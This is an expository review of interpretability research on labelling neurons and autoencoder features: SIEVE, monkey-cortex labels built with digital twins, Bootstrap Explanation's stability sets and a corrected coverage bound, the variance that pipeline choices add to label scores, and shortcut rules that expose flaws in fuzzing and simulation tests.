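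Output neurons offer a more independent test because their correct labels are known. SIEVE and CLIP-Dissect scored almost the same on this test. When both used the same list of common words, the labels' similarity to the correct ones was 0.791 for SIEVE and 0.787 for CLIP-Dissect. With a different list, CLIP-Dissect reached 0.794. SIEVE's large advantage therefore appears only on the score it also uses to choose its labels.

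The final check seems useful when the image generator is a poor match for the network. Ji and colleagues tested a network trained on satellite photographs, which look very different from the generated pictures. SIEVE's activation rate was 84 per cent for a network trained on ordinary scenes and 75 per cent for the satellite network, while CLIP-Dissect's fell from 57 to 43 per cent. The check can also discard a correct label because the generator draws the concept from the wrong angle.

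### When no label is the right answer

A method that always returns a label will give an inaccurate one to a neuron that has no describable pattern. Leaving that neuron unlabelled is more accurate and shows the user which parts of the network remain unexplained. FALCON also leaves some neurons unlabelled.

Declining also limits a method's average to the neurons it labels. Suppose a method labels 100 neurons, half with an activation rate of 0.9 and half with 0.3, for an average of 0.6. If it declines to label the second half, the average rises to 0.9, but it has explained no additional neurons. To compare two methods fairly, researchers could score both on the same neurons or publish the share of neurons labelled alongside the average.

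Ji and colleagues do not report how many neurons passed the selection or how many labels passed the check. If each unlabelled neuron counted as zero, SIEVE would have to label at least 67 per cent (57.9 divided by 86.3) of the neurons to match CLIP-Dissect's average. This scoring would underrate SIEVE where it was right to leave a neuron unlabelled, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the unreported counts. Raising $\beta$ from 4 to 12 changed SIEVE's average by less than one point, but a higher $\beta$ can only reduce the number of neurons that get a label.

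It is also unclear whether the neurons SIEVE leaves unlabelled are redundant. When Ji and colleagues switched off a neuron that responds to cats' eyes, the network became worse mainly at recognising cats. The same experiment on the unlabelled neurons would show whether the network needs them. If switching one off reduced accuracy, that neuron would have a function that SIEVE had failed to describe.

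### Labelling neurons in the monkey brain

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, applied the same approach to 438 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and 205 in V4, a middle stage that responds to more complex shapes, colours and textures. A monkey saw at most 15,000 different images in a recording session, too few to map a neuron's responses thoroughly, so the researchers used a "digital twin", a neural network trained to predict how strongly a particular neuron fires when the monkey sees an image.

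Each label takes five steps:

1. The twin predicts the neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and the researchers keep the 15 with the highest predictions and the 15 with the lowest.
2. Google's model Gemini 3.0 Pro describes each photograph in a detailed paragraph.
3. Gemini reads the 15 descriptions from one end of the range and writes a label for what they share, including colours, size and position, and what can vary.
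4. Gemini turns the label into 15 varied prompts, and the image generator Imagen 4.0 draws a picture for each.
5. The twin predicts the response to these pictures, after a search over rotations, small shifts and small changes of size.

Gemini compares written descriptions because models of this kind are poor at finding what many pictures have in common, especially a simple property such as the angle of an edge. For one V4 neuron, the resulting label described a glossy, eye-like shape with a bright highlight. The generated pictures reproduced the shape but did not show that the background colour could vary.

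### Success rates and controls

The test asks whether the predicted response to a neuron's generated pictures is extreme compared with its responses to the 1.2 million photographs. As a control, Lad and colleagues put random photographs through the same search over rotations, shifts and sizes. The last two columns give the share of neurons that met each criterion:

| Area and type of label | Neurons | Criterion | Pictures from the label | Random photographs |
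|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | 205 | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, exciting | 205 | above 99th percentile | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | 166 | below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, suppressing | 166 | below 1st percentile | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, exciting | 438 | above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, exciting | 438 | above 99th percentile | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | 343 | below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |
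| V1, suppressing | 343 | below 1st percentile | 47.8% | 4.0% |

The labels clearly carry information about the neurons, but how much depends on a detail of the scoring. According to the published results, a neuron counts as a success if its best generated picture meets the criterion. With 15 random photographs, the chance that the best one is above the 95th percentile is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or 54 per cent, before any rotation. For the 99th percentile it is 14 per cent. The control figures are far lower, so the control can't have used the best of 15, and part of the gap between the labels and the control may come from giving the labels more attempts. Another passage describes a median over each neuron's pictures. If both the labels and the control were scored by that median, the comparison is fair and the result is stronger than it first appears.

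The 95th percentile is also a modest target, since 60,000 of the photographs exceed it. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching it is a weaker result than matching the 15 photographs the label was based on.

The search over rotations creates a separate problem in V1, where many neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. Because the search turns every picture through the full circle, the label "vertical edges" could pass the check even if the neuron responds only to horizontal ones. The researchers included the search because image generators can't reliably draw an edge at an exact angle, but it means the check doesn't test the orientation in a V1 label, which is often the most important part.

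Testing each neuron with pictures drawn from another neuron's label would show how specific the labels are. Lad and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They compared every pair of neurons and found that those whose strongest images produced similar activity across the population tended to have similar labels. The correlation was 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, compared with at most about 0.01 in nearly all trials with shuffled neurons. The labels are therefore not interchangeable, though they seem less specific in V1.

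### What a check on a model leaves untested

The twin selects the photographs used to write the label and also scores the pictures generated from it. If it wrongly predicts that a neuron responds to eyes, it will select photographs of eyes, Gemini will describe eyes, and the pictures generated from that description will pass. Passing the check therefore shows that the label fits the twin, but whether it fits the living neuron depends on the twin's accuracy.

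The recordings and twins come from *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), by Karantzas, Franke and colleagues. They kept a neuron only if the twin's predictions had a correlation above 0.4 with its average responses to images left out of training. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16 per cent of the variation in those responses. Nearly all V1 neurons met the standard, but only 205 of 394 V4 neurons did. The 96.1 per cent success rate for V4 therefore means 197 neurons, half of those recorded. As with SIEVE, the average covers only the selected neurons, but here the others were excluded because the twin predicted their responses poorly, which does not show whether they could be labelled.

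A peer reviewer of *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* thought that losing half the V4 neurons could cast doubt on the V4 results. The reviewer also pointed out that nobody had validated the twins' responses to the much larger set of images. The researchers attributed the losses to the complexity of V4 and to context missing from the models, and said they had analysed only well-predicted neurons.

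Karantzas and colleagues had also run two checks. In the first, independently trained models, which for V4 had a different design, agreed on which images were extreme. These models learned from the same recordings, however, so they could share errors caused by gaps in the data. The second check used the recorded responses to the test images. For neurons with graded responses, the images with the highest and lowest predictions tended to produce high and low firing, respectively.

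Better evidence comes from a separate experiment on living V4 neurons. In *A Tale of Two Tails*, Gondur, Stan and colleagues (2026) had models choose, from 500,000 photographs, the ten that should most excite each neuron and the ten that should most suppress it, then showed these to the monkey in a later session. For the typical neuron, the response to the exciting photographs was at the 98.5th percentile of its responses to random photographs, and the response to the suppressing ones was at the 5.5th. Models of this kind can therefore find photographs that strongly excite or suppress real neurons.

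That result supports the first step of Lad and colleagues' method but doesn't validate the last, because no monkey has seen the pictures generated from their labels. Those pictures may contain oddities that affect a twin and a living neuron differently. Gemini, Imagen and the V4 twin also all learned from images much like ImageNet's, which Lad and colleagues warn may inflate the success rates. They recommend repeating the work with other kinds of image, such as scientific or artistic ones, and recording from real neurons.

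### Labels for what suppresses a neuron

Many neurons in the visual cortex fire steadily even when the monkey looks at a blank grey screen, so an image can lower the firing rate as well as raise it. Gondur and colleagues found that some photographs pushed the firing of V4 neurons below its rate for the blank screen, which means these images suppressed the neurons rather than just failing to excite them. The suppressing images had features as vivid and specific as those of the exciting images.

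A label for what excites such a neuron covers only part of its behaviour. Karantzas and colleagues tried to predict V4 twins' responses to an image from its similarity to the neuron's most exciting images and to its most suppressing ones. For neurons with graded responses, the two similarities together explained 23 per cent of the variation on average, compared with 4 per cent when random images replaced both sets. Replacing only the suppressing images also made predictions worse for these neurons, but made little difference for neurons that are silent on most images.

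The suppressing label also needs its own evidence, because neither group of researchers found a consistent relation between what excites a neuron and what suppresses it. Someone who knows that curved outlines excite a neuron can't infer that straight ones suppress it.

Lad and colleagues labelled what suppresses a neuron only if the neuron had graded responses, as about four fifths of the total did. SIEVE's selection rule would probably reject many of these neurons, because steady firing raises the median and lowers the ratio. The problem is smaller in artificial networks, where many neurons pass through a function that turns every negative value into zero. All suppressing images then give the same activation, so there is nothing to label. To find out what suppresses such a neuron, a researcher has to look at its value before that function is applied.

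In V1, labels for what suppresses a neuron met the 5th-percentile criterion for only 56.6 per cent of neurons. Lad and colleagues suggest that ordinary language may be too coarse to describe fine patterns of edges, or that many different images suppress the same neuron and one description can't cover them all. Labels for what excites V1 neurons did much better. The two kinds of label should therefore be judged separately, because a neuron can have an accepted label for what excites it and none for what suppresses it.

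## Bootstrap Explanation: measuring whether a label is stable

SIEVE and the project on monkey neurons wrote each label once, from one set of photographs. Different photographs might have led to different labels, and testing the finished label doesn't show how often that would happen. Yan and colleagues study this question for methods that choose a label from a fixed list. They derive a limit on how far a label's measured score can be from its true score. They also propose Bootstrap Explanation, a procedure that reports a set of plausible labels instead of one.

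### Choosing a concept from a list

In the theory, $f$ is the neuron's activation on an image and $c$ is the probability that the image shows a given concept. A similarity score, such as accuracy or IoU, measures how well the two match. Its true value, $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$, covers the whole distribution of images. Researchers can only estimate it from a probing dataset $D$, and they choose the concept in the list $C$ with the highest estimate:

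$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C}\ \widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f, c; D)$$

Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect both fit this description, but they use different concept lists and similarity scores. Formally, a label is faithful if its true similarity to the neuron is high, and stable if the method would choose the same label with other probing datasets.

Yan and colleagues describe labelling as roughly the inverse of machine learning. Training searches for a network that matches human labels, while labelling searches for a human concept that matches part of a network. Both choose the best of many options using a limited sample, so the chosen option may fit that sample by luck. Learning theory has tools for estimating how much of the fit could be due to luck.

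### The gap between measured and true similarity

The simplest case is the accuracy of a single concept. Count the neuron as either active or inactive on each image, and let accuracy be the share of $n$ images on which the neuron and the concept agree. If the images are independent draws from the distribution, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured accuracy $\hat{s}$ differs from the true accuracy $s$ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

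$$P(|\hat{s} - s| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an accepted risk $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$.

This margin is too small for a label chosen from a list, because the best of many estimates tends to be too high, as with LINE's concepts. All the estimates have to be within the margin at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of them misses is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Allowing each concept a risk of only $\delta/|C|$ therefore keeps the total risk at $\delta$, and the margin becomes

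$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 50,000 images, 1,000 concepts and 95 per cent confidence, this is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40{,}000}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.010$$

The chosen label's estimate could be 0.010 too high and the best label's estimate 0.010 too low, so with 95 per cent confidence, the chosen label's true accuracy is at most about 0.02 below that of the best label on the list.

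The margin depends on the length of the list only through its logarithm, so going from 1,000 concepts to 20,000 raises it only from 0.010 to 0.012. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Yan and colleagues found the same rate in simulations with 1,000 candidate concepts, the rarest of which appeared in about one image in 10,000.

### Why rare concepts are a problem

For AUC, the margin also depends on the share $\rho$ of images that show the concept. Yan and colleagues take the one-concept version from Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2004), in *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*, and the union bound extends it to a list:

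$$r_{\mathrm{AUC}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

If every concept appears in one image in 1,000, as in ImageNet's validation set, the margin is about 0.33. A label with a measured AUC of 0.80 could then have a true AUC of 0.47, which is no better than a useless label's. The margin is this wide because only 50 images show the concept, and the other 49,950 don't make up for that. Reducing it to 0.010, the margin for accuracy, would take about 50 million images.

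Other scores also depend on only some of the images. Suppose the neuron counts as active on the top 5 per cent of the 50,000 images, as in Yan and colleagues' simulations, and 45 of the 50 images that show the concept are among them:

| Score | Images that determine the margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50,000 | 0.010 |
| Recall: share of activating images that fit the label | 2,500 | 0.046 |
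| IoU | 2,505 | 0.046 |
| Precision: share of fitting images that activate the neuron | 50 | 0.33 |
| AUC | about 50 | 0.33 |

Yan and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round. In their simulation of a concept this rare, accuracy had the smallest error, and the two scores at the bottom of the table had much larger errors than IoU and recall.

Accuracy is not a good choice for rare concepts, even though its margin is small. If a neuron is active on exactly one ImageNet class, the correct class name has an accuracy of 1, but any other class name has 0.998, because it is wrong about only 100 of the 50,000 photographs. The guarantee allows the chosen label to be up to 0.02 below the best, so all 1,000 names satisfy it. IoU has a similar problem in the table's example, where the concept's true IoU is only about 0.018, less than half the margin.

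These margins are worst cases that hold for any neuron, and the real error is often smaller. When Yan and colleagues measured the errors for a ResNet-50's output neurons on ImageNet photographs, AUC did much better than in their simulations. They suggest this is because these neurons separate their own class from the rest especially well. A neuron in the middle of the network may not separate any concept so cleanly, and someone labelling it for the first time can't know in advance whether it does.

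The direct remedy is to collect more images of the rare concepts. An AUC margin of 0.1 requires about 530 images per concept instead of 50. Generated images could supply the rest, but the margin would then apply to the generator's images of the concept rather than to photographs.

Even with unlimited data, the theory guarantees only that the chosen label scores close to the best label on the list, and even the best label may fit poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that some scores can't detect a label that is too narrow or too broad.

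### Resampling the dataset

To measure stability directly, researchers would collect many probing datasets and label the neuron on each. Bootstrap Explanation imitates this with one dataset:

1. Draw images at random from the probing dataset until the new dataset is as large as the original. The same image can come up more than once, so some images appear several times and others not at all.
2. Label the neuron using the new dataset.
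3. Repeat both steps 100 times and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, add labels to a set until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

Suppose "dog" wins 70 of 100 runs, "fur" 20, "cat" 7 and "sofa" 3. The first two labels cover 90 runs, which is not enough, so the procedure adds "cat" and reports a set of three. If "dog" had won 96 runs, it would have been the only label in the set.

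The procedure works with any method that chooses a label from a list, and it takes far less time than labelling the neuron 100 times from scratch, because the images go through the network only once. For CLIP-Dissect with a list of 1,198 concepts, the 100 runs added about 65 seconds to the 212 seconds needed to compute the activations. With a list of 20,000 words, they added 349 seconds to the 278 needed for the activations, mainly because CLIP-Dissect's score is slow to compute on long lists.

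### Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect

Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to both methods on three image networks. This table gives the average share of runs won by the most frequent label, followed by the average number of labels needed to cover 90 per cent of runs:

| Network | Network Dissection | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% / 2.08 | 66.9% / 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% / 1.34 | 51.2% / 5.93 |
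| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% / 6.99 | 53.7% / 5.61 |

On the ResNet-50, a single run of CLIP-Dissect gives a neuron a label other than its most frequent one about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth of the time for Network Dissection. This variation isn't visible in a published list with one label per neuron.

Network Dissection's labels for the ResNet-50 were also more concrete than CLIP-Dissect's, which included "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of each concept in the image. That can't be the whole explanation, because Network Dissection was much less stable than CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base. Stability in one network is therefore poor evidence that a labelling method will be stable in another.

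The list of concepts also affects these figures. If it contains both "sofa" and "couch", the label may be "sofa" in some runs and "couch" in others, so it looks unstable although its meaning hardly changes. A neuron with two real meanings can produce the same split. The counts alone don't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read the labels in the set.

### Checking the coverage theorem

Yan and colleagues also state a theorem about how likely the set is to contain the correct concept, $c^*$. It assumes that $c^*$ is on the list and that its true similarity exceeds that of every other concept by at least $\Delta$. If all the estimates in a run are within $\Delta/2$ of their true values, $c^*$ wins that run. Let $p$ be the risk at which the margin $r$ equals $\Delta/2$. Then $c^*$ loses a run with probability at most $p$.

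Let $K$ be the number of runs and $k(S)$ the number won by labels in the set $S$. If $c^*$ is outside the set, it can have won only the other runs, of which there are $K - k(S)$. It therefore lost at least $k(S)$ runs. If the runs are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of so many losses, and

$$P(c^* \in S) \ge \sum_{i=0}^{k(S)-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

Strictly, the number used here should be fixed in advance, but $k(S)$ depends on the results. The threshold of 95 can replace it because $k(S)$ is never below 95.

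The published theorem has the same sum but ends it at $K - k(S) - 1$, which can't be the intended limit. If $S$ contains every label that won a run, then $k(S) = K$, so the published sum has no terms and guarantees nothing, even though no other set of winning labels is more likely to contain $c^*$. The proof has related errors. One step gives the probability of at most $t$ wins where it needs the probability of at least $t$, and the last line swaps $p$ and $1-p$.

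For the sets that Yan and colleagues report, the error makes the guarantee weaker than it should be, but the guarantee still holds. With 100 runs, 95 of them covered, and $p = 0.05$, the published formula gives 44 per cent and the corrected one gives almost 100 per cent. The published formula would overstate the guarantee only for a set that covers fewer than half the runs. In February 2026, the paper's public record still listed only the original version of 19 December 2025, and their project page showed no correction in June 2026.

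### Resamples are not independent

More seriously, the corrected formula assumes that the runs are independent, but all the resamples come from one dataset. Even if $c^*$ loses each run with probability 0.9, the formula gives a coverage of 94 per cent, because $c^*$ would win about ten of 100 independent runs and so would rarely be among the labels left out. But if the dataset happens to favour a wrong concept, nearly every resample favours it too, and $c^*$ can lose almost all 100 runs.

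A weaker guarantee holds even if the runs are not independent. On average, $c^*$ loses at most $Kp$ runs, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it loses at least 95 of 100 is at most $100p/95$, or about $1.05p$. With this guarantee, 100 runs provide no more assurance than one.

In this version, $p$ has to be the risk for a resample, which is higher than for a new dataset because the resample differs from the original dataset, which itself differs from the true distribution. To keep the total error within $\Delta/2$, each of these two errors has to stay within $\Delta/4$. With 50,000 images and 1,000 concepts, $c^*$ would need to lead by about 0.04 in accuracy to guarantee 89 per cent coverage. With AUC and concepts that appear in one image in 1,000, it would need to lead by 1.3, which is impossible because AUC can't exceed 1.

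Applying any version of the theorem requires a value for $\Delta$, which nobody knows for a real neuron. Nobody can be sure that the correct concept is on the list either, and Yan and colleagues have no formula for the margin of CLIP-Dissect's score. The reported sets are therefore better read as showing how much the label varies when the images change a little, rather than as having a known chance of containing the correct label.

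### Free-text labels and revision loops

Most newer systems write labels in free text, so the 100 runs could produce 100 different wordings. "Dogs", "dog faces" and "canine animals" would count as three labels unless a rule specifies which wordings agree. A loose rule might merge "n't" with "can't", a distinction SAGE's tests revealed, while a strict rule would make every label look unstable. Comparing what the labels predict is safer than comparing their words. Two labels agree if they pick out the same inputs from a test set that includes near misses.

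The accuracy margin can be small even when there are many possible labels. A vocabulary of 20,000 words gives about $3 \times 10^{21}$ five-word sequences, but the margin on 50,000 images would still be only 0.023. Marking 50,000 images for each label is a bigger obstacle. Most revision loops score their labels on a few dozen inputs at most, and with 25 inputs the margin would be larger than 1.

The calculation for a loop also has to count every label the loop could have proposed, not just those it tried. If a loop uses the results on some images to write ten labels and then scores them on the same images, treating the ten as a list fixed in advance gives too small a margin. If researchers instead test only the final label on 1,000 new inputs, the one-concept margin of 0.043 for accuracy applies, however many labels the loop tried.

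Measuring stability takes longer for a loop, because each resample requires a full run. For LINE, 100 runs would take 10 to 15 hours per neuron. Resampling only the images used for the final scores would be faster, but it would miss any variation in the proposals. Neither method measures variation from changing the prompt or the labelling model.

### A wrong label can be perfectly stable

In Yan and colleagues' X-ray example, a neuron seems to respond to lung opacity but actually responds to one hospital's markings. Suppose the probing dataset has 10,000 X-rays, of which 1,000 show lung opacity. All 1,000 come from that hospital, which contributed no others, and the neuron is active on exactly these 1,000. If "lung opacity" is on the list of candidate labels and "hospital marking" isn't, "lung opacity" matches the neuron perfectly in every resample and wins all 100 runs. An X-ray from another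 hospital that also showed lung opacity could refute the label, but resampling can't produce one because it only draws from the existing dataset.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should report confidence sets for their explanations and determine whether the evidence supports a single explanation or only a group of equivalent ones. Bootstrap Explanation partly meets the first requirement. It doesn't meet the second, because the two explanations make identical predictions on these X-rays, and only a different kind of X-ray can distinguish them.

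Replacing the dataset can have a much larger effect than resampling it. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons of a scene classifier, once with images from the dataset ADE20k and once with images from Pascal. Sixty of the neurons got very different labels. These are some of the labels, with their scores:

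| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus (0.067) | bus (0.200) |
| 239 | pool-table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |
| 446 | pool-table (0.193) | tv (0.086) |

All eight labels pass Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04. Neuron 386 also shows why exact wording is a poor test of agreement. The other three neurons might each respond to two concepts, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other. They suspect the labels disagree because the datasets' contents differ. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's images but only 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. They recommend using a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. Resampling ADE20k could not have revealed the disagreement, because every resample would still consist of ADE20k images.

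*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined neurons in the language model BERT by reading the sentences that activated them most. The top sentences from a single dataset often shared a clear pattern, but another dataset gave a different one. For neuron 221, one pattern was song titles. Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, its top sentences had nothing to do with song titles and seemed to be about historical events or to begin with a date. A survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), reports that the neurons in this study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. The BERT study attributes the illusion of a single pattern partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one dataset and recommends using several.

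Bootstrap Explanation keeps the labelled unit fixed and changes only the inputs, but features have another source of instability, because retraining the autoencoder from a different random seed can produce different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) measures how often each GPT-2 feature reappears after such retraining. It also covers autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Those features did not reappear across seeds, yet their labels could still get high detection scores.

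## How much a score depends on the labelling pipeline

Bootstrap Explanation resamples the images and leaves the rest of the procedure alone. But a label's score also depends on which texts the explainer sees, which model writes the label and how someone builds the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a team at ETH Zürich measured the effect of such choices on sparse-autoencoder features from two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They varied five factors, one at a time:

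| Factor | Versions compared |
|---|---|
| Corpus | the Pile (mixed web text), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Draw | five random sets of ten texts, taken from the 100 that activate the feature most |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Wording | the original label and three paraphrases |
| Architecture | three designs of sparse autoencoder |

Gemini Flash did all the scoring, using simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, the model picks out the texts that clearly express the label, and the score is high if those texts are the ones that activate the feature most.

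### Splitting the variance of a score

Variance decomposition divides the spread in a set of scores among its causes. Suppose three features get these scores from two draws of texts:

| Feature | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The squared distances of the six scores from their average of 0.5 add up to 0.40. Replacing each score with its feature's average gives a sum of 0.16, so differences between features account for 40 per cent of the variance. Replacing each score with its draw's average gives 0.24, so differences between draws account for the other 60 per cent. The features rank the same in both draws, but a threshold of 0.6 accepts A and B in the first draw and none in the second.

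If A and C swap their scores in draw 2, the ranking reverses between draws and every feature averages 0.5, so the features' share falls to zero. The draw still accounts for 60 per cent, and the other 40 per cent comes from the features' scores changing by different amounts between draws.

### The share of each factor

The team estimated these shares with a statistical model. Each cell gives the percentage for Pythia and then for Apertus:

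| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

In every row of the table, the four pipeline choices together account for more of the variance than the architecture does. The exact percentages are less certain, because the paper's main text attributes 59 per cent of the variance in Pythia's simulation scores to the draw, while the table shows 50.

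The rows add up to about 100 without the feature itself, although the model includes a term for it. The feature's share has to come from a separate calculation, the intraclass correlation. It varies one factor and gives the proportion of the variance due to lasting differences between features:

| Score | Corpus varies | Draw varies | Explainer varies | Wording varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.03 / 0.16 | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
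| Detection | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
| Fuzzing | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| Purity | 0.12 / 0.11 | −0.01 / −0.08 | 0.48 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Values at or below zero mean that one feature's scores differ from each other as much as different features' scores do. Paraphrasing a label barely affects simulation or detection scores, but when other texts are chosen, one feature's simulation scores vary almost as much as those of different features. Fuzzing scores are unreliable even when only the label's wording changes, which is a concern because they should depend on its meaning. The low values for corpus are partly legitimate, because a feature may behave differently on computer code and on encyclopedia articles.

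For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Three of the draws have identical labels as published, yet their simulation scores were 0.73, 0.25 and −0.01. Comparing the wording of labels therefore can't replace repeating the scoring.

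Two details suggest that the draw matters less in other pipelines. With the published prompt, the simulation produces one number per text instead of the usual one per token. A correlation over ten texts is very noisy, with a standard deviation of about one third when the true value is zero. The draws also seem to differ systematically. The average simulation score was 0.52 in the third draw and −0.12 in the fifth on Pythia, and 0.46 and −0.13 on Apertus. Averages over more than 150 features shouldn't differ that much by chance, especially in the same order for both models. Perhaps each draw picked the same ranks from every feature's list of 100 texts. If so, the draw's large share partly reflects those five particular selections.

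### Whether rankings survive

A shift that affects all features equally would not change their ranking, so the team also compared lists of the ten highest-scoring features. When only the draw changed, the lists based on simulation scores overlapped about as much as random lists would. Paraphrasing left the lists mostly unchanged. On Pythia, the overlap was equivalent to sharing nine of ten features for detection and seven for simulation.

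Changing the explainer had a large effect on which features ranked in the top ten. The published overlaps for Pythia correspond to six shared features for purity, four for simulation, three for fuzzing and one for detection, even though detection had the highest intraclass correlation of the four. Detection used ten activating and ten inactive texts, so its scores move in steps of 0.05. Many features therefore tie, and which of them reach the top ten is largely arbitrary.

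The ranking of autoencoder designs also depends on which score is used. On Apertus, the Matryoshka design averaged higher than BatchTopK on simulation (0.68 against 0.51) but lower on detection (0.62 against 0.70). The paper calls all the differences on Apertus small, but the detection gap is about 0.7 standard deviations, based on the averages and spreads it reports. These differences may not come from the design, though. In the experiment on explainers, the same BatchTopK autoencoder averaged 0.67 on simulation instead of 0.51, with the same corpus and explainer. This may be because the two experiments sampled features separately and many Apertus features had fewer than ten activating texts.

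The team recommends repeating the scoring with several draws before comparing methods. An intraclass correlation below 0.5, or top lists that overlap less than twice as much as random ones, should count as a warning. The team also wants papers to report the corpus, how many texts the explainer saw and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer's version and at least one measure of stability. Papers should also report the scoring model and its prompt, since Transluce's labels for Llama scored much lower with a second simulator. A threshold such as OpenAI's 0.8 therefore means little unless readers know which pipeline produced the score.

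### Scoring a label without reading it

A repeatable score can still contain little information about the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) looked for simple rules that do well on standard tests while ignoring both the label and the text.

Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for features of GPT-2 small contain such a cue. Each activating example is a 17-token excerpt cut around the strongest activation, which fell on the ninth token in 91 per cent of activating examples across 500 random features. Fuzzing marks the active tokens in these excerpts, so the ninth token is nearly always marked. In the inactive excerpts, the marks fall on a fixed set of positions that almost never includes the ninth. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked therefore gets nearly every example right.

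The number of marks also reveals whether an excerpt is activating, since activating excerpts have 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones have 3.6. This difference arises because the software marks only the stronger activations in an activating excerpt, but includes the weak ones when calculating how many tokens to mark in an inactive one.

For simulation, a rule can predict activity on the middle token and none elsewhere. OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL contain a different cue, because the files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts before the random ones. Predicting activity throughout the first five gives a better score than GPT-4's predictions:

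| Test | Rule that ignores the label | Rule's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | is the ninth token marked? | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing, GPT-2 small | how many tokens are marked? | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | how many tokens are marked? | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 small | predict the middle token | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Simulation, GPT-2 XL | predict the first five excerpts | 0.23 | 0.16 |

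The fuzzing figures are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on activating excerpts and the accuracy on inactive ones. Guessing gives 0.5. Detection has no comparable row because it shows the excerpts without marks.

Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software's code and had to infer which version was used. If the marks in inactive excerpts were at random positions instead, the ninth-token rule would score 0.88, only slightly above the language models. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions.

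These results show that a high score is possible without the label, but they don't show that the language models got their scores that way. GPT-4 never saw the order of OpenAI's excerpts. In the first 50 features, the ninth-token rule gave the wrong answer on 16 excerpts for each scoring model, and the models judged 14 or 15 of them correctly. That suggests they weren't relying on the position of the marks, though 16 excerpts is a very small sample. Their accuracy tended to be higher on features where counting marks worked well, so they may have used the number of marks as a cue.

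### Wrong labels and missing labels

The most direct check is to give the scorer another feature's label. Chen did this with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Scorer and test | Correct label | Another unit's label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, simulation on ordinary web text | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simulation on ordinary web text | 0.194 | 0.019 |
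| Jev, simulation on OpenAI's GPT-2 XL data | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Jev, detection on Neuronpedia's excerpts | 0.803 | 0.504 |

With the wrong label, each score falls to about the level of guessing, so both models use the label. A simulation score of 0.33 with a baseline of 0.01 is better evidence for a label than a fuzzing score of 0.84 on a test where ignoring the label gives a score of 0.98.

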